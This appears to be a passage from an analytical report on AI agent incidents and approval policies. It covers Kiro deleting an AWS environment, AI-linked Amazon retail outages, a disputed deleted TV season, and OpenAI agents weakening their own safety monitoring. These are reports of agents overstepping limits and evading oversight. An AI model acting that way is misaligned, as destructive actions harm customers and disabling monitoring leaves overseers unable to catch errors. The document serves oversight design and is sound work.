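In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service for tracking spending, failed in a region of mainland China. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let the AI tool Kiro make certain changes (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*). Kiro had concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that such tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

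Amazon disputes the cause. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In a published reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

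The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and nothing in the Financial Times' account rules out a misconfigured role. A misconfigured role would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true, but it doesn't establish how often it would happen. An engineer with the same role might have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this because it published no error rates for work done with or without them.

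Amazon's response to the outage is harder to reconcile with its explanation, which blamed access. It added several safeguards, and the one it named in its reply was mandatory peer review for production access. If that means a colleague checks each change, the safeguard moves a decision to that colleague, even though Amazon blamed access. If it means a colleague checks who receives access, the safeguard matches the explanation, but the agent could still choose to delete anything it had been given access to.

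In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an AWS spokesperson says that users have to configure which actions Kiro can take. It is unclear whether the engineer had turned off Kiro's default request for approval or had approved the deletion when asked. Kiro's autonomy level would differ between those two cases, but the outage would have been the same.

### Amazon's shop in March 2026

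Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a roughly six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

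Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. It didn't say which outage this was.

According to Amazon, this tool investigated and advised while a person did the work, like agent A in the online shop. An autonomy scale would put it near the bottom. A profile would show that it had discretion over gathering information, which is where the mistake entered. The profile would therefore have been more useful for finding the weak point, although neither measure would have shown that the wiki was out of date.

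The companies and the press also disagree about what changed afterwards. A Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a new requirement for junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools, and Fortune (2026) also carries the denial. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained internal documents in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may well have added some friction without a formal rule.

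### A deleted television series

The finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series, disappeared from a server in October 2026, and it is disputed whether an AI agent was involved. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), the newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server and that the agent wiped the season. The broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026), also citing *Aftonbladet*, puts the loss at hundreds of days of work.

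*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated the deletion and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup and said the raw footage had survived. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* speculates that the reported agent may have managed files, but nobody has said publicly what its job was.

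On either account, a failed backup would explain why the loss was so large, but not who or what deleted the files. TV4's investigation is better evidence on that question than unnamed sources are, although a broadcaster also has reasons to prefer a simple explanation. An incident list compiled on 16 October would probably have included the case as an agent deletion, but one compiled on 20 October might not have. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry handles a similar dispute better by giving both accounts of the AWS outage.

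### Limits that agents changed for themselves

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't classify the incidents as its most severe.

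Here the agent took discretion at the first decision point, where people set the limits. Unlike deleting the wrong table, weakening monitoring makes every later mistake harder to catch, so it raises the share of uncaught errors at all the other points in the expected-loss sum. An assigned profile would have shown a 0 for setting the limits both before and after the incident. AWS does not let its agent change its own permission boundaries, even with an operator's approval, which is a sensible safeguard against a related problem.

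| Case | Feng and colleagues' level | Where harm entered | Discretion | Access that made it possible | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | 4 or 5 | Choosing the action | Assigned, on the Financial Times' account | A role broader than expected | Unclear in Kiro; no second person |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | 1 or 2 | Gathering information | Assigned | The engineer's own access | The engineer chose to follow the advice |
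| Television series | Unclear | Disputed | Unclear | Access to the server, on *Aftonbladet*'s account | Unclear |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Unclear | Setting the goal and limits | Taken | Ability to affect monitoring | Unclear |

The autonomy levels are again a matter of judgement. Only one incident has a fairly clear level, which is low, and it was part of a week of serious outages. The Kiro outage, at a higher level, affected one service in one region. Two cases can't show that low-autonomy agents do more damage, but they do show that the level is a poor guide to how far a mistake will spread.

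### One approval before an irreversible change

A natural proposal is to keep only IMDA's checkpoint before irreversible actions and let agents do everything else freely.

Taken literally, the rule would have missed every case in the table. Amazon rebuilt the Cost Explorer environment, TV4 can recut its series from the raw footage, and OpenAI could presumably restore its monitoring. The harm came from how long the repair took, or from what went unseen in the meantime. The rule would need to cover changes that are slow or expensive to undo, and a deployer would have to estimate the time and expense in advance. AWS avoids this estimate by listing kinds of operation, such as deletion, instead of rating how reversible each one is.

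A looser version could require approval for deleting anything live and for changing safety controls. It would have triggered in six of the seven coding and operations cases, counting the four deletions by coding agents and excluding the disputed television case. In four of the six (Replit, PocketOS, Kiro and OpenAI), an attentive approver would probably have seen that the action itself was wrong. In the other two, the 48,000-file and Mythic Society deletions, the request would have looked like a routine cleanup. The seventh case, Amazon's retail incident, wouldn't have triggered the rule unless the engineer deleted something.

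Four out of seven is a majority, but it isn't convincing evidence for the rule. The count assumes the approver would have been paying attention, and the rule was written after the cases were known, which is the same mistake as fitting a detailed profile to last year's incidents. We also can't tell from these cases how many harmless deletions the rule would have delayed.

Serious harm can also come from a series of small steps. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about incident-response agents, on how an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. Suppose a website slows down because its database is overloaded. The agent blames the web servers and restarts them, and they all reconnect at once, which adds to the database's load. It then starts more servers, which increase the load further.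 Every action is easy to undo and none would trigger the rule, yet the site goes down. A limit on how many repairs the agent may attempt before it calls an engineer would help more here. That limit belongs to the last decision point, stopping or handing back.

### Slower recovery

The main objection to approvals in operations is that customers wait while an engineer reads the request. If the agent finds the cause in four minutes and the engineer on call takes 12 to answer, waiting for approval takes up three quarters of the time before the repair starts.

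The available figures suggest that much of the gain in speed doesn't depend on removing approval. InfoQ (2026) quotes the developer Sebastian Korfmann on results from the preview of AWS's agent, which cut the average time to resolve an incident by up to 75%. The agent couldn't make changes at that stage, so people still carried out every repair. A 75% cut would shorten a two-hour outage to 30 minutes, and removing approval could save only the part of those 30 minutes spent on approval. The 75% figure is the best result, though, and other customers may have saved much less.

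Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the action. Let *w* be the share of proposed repairs that would cause a further outage, *c* the share of those that the approver stops, and *D* the length of that outage. Counting only lost time, approval pays for itself if it delays each repair by less than

*w* × *c* × *D*

Suppose 1% of proposed repairs would cause a further outage and the approver stops 60% of those. For a deletion that could take a service down for 13 hours (780 minutes), the break-even delay is 0.01 × 0.6 × 780 ≈ 4.7 minutes. For a restart that causes a minute of downtime, it is 0.36 seconds. By this measure, an agent should restart servers without asking, while deletions justify a wait of a few minutes, or considerably longer if the risk is above 1% or they could also destroy data. If the approver is as inattentive as the paid testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands,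 the break-even delay for the deletion falls to about one minute.

Microsoft's customers can partly follow such a policy, because they choose a mode for each response plan. Either a profile or a separate level for each kind of action could describe the policy, as with Dayos's groups of requests.

### Routine approval

The other objection is that people stop reading the approval requests. In a Microsoft demonstration, Azure SRE Agent repaired two faults with "just approval clicks". One fault was a failing health check, which the agent traced to a database that no longer accepted connections from the public internet. The agent turned public access back on and added a firewall rule. That was the right repair in the demonstration, but in a real company a security team might have closed the database on purpose. Reopening it would still make the health check pass, and an engineer who wanted the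 alarm to stop might easily approve.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds of request they consistently approve to autonomous mode. This leaves fewer requests to review, so people may pay more attention to the rest. However, a careless reviewer also approves requests consistently. The trial period is also short. An alarm that goes off once a day produces 28 requests in four weeks, and even if all 28 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 10% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, since 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). That is enough evidence to automate restarts, but not to automate anything that could cause a 13-hour outage.

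### What happens when the approval moves

No organisation seems to have published incident rates from before and after it moved one approval step and changed nothing else about its agents. Several have made similar changes.

After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced peer review, staff training and other safeguards at the same time, and it has published no incident rates, so the effect of peer review can't be isolated. A year without another such outage would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. If these outages happened once a year on average, there would be a 37% chance of a year without one even if the safeguards did nothing. Amazon's retail business doesn't provide a before-and-after comparison either, because Amazon denies that it introduced an approval rule there.

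Microsoft, by contrast, has apparently loosened its approval requirements. In an earlier guide, it told users that they had to approve any action the agent took on their behalf, whereas incident response plans now start in autonomous mode. If Microsoft has compared outages or failed repairs under the two arrangements, it doesn't appear to have released the results.

AWS made the clearest change, since on a known date its agent went from never making changes to making them with approval. In a profile, the value for carrying out the action rises from 0 to 1. But the agent also needed a new role with more permissions, so a later rise in incidents could come from the wider access as easily as from the extra discretion. AWS records who or what made each change, so it could at least count the agent's failed changes.

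Azure's settings would allow a better experiment. A large customer could keep the model, permissions and instructions the same, randomly assign similar alarms to review or autonomous mode, and record how often a repair caused further damage and how long each outage lasted. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall in damaging repairs from 2% to 1% would require about 2,300 repairs in each group, which is a lot for one company but not for a cloud provider with many customers. The assignment has to be random because companies that follow Microsoft's advice move the easiest and most predictable repairs to autonomous mode first, which would make repairs made without approval look safer in their ordinary records than approved ones.
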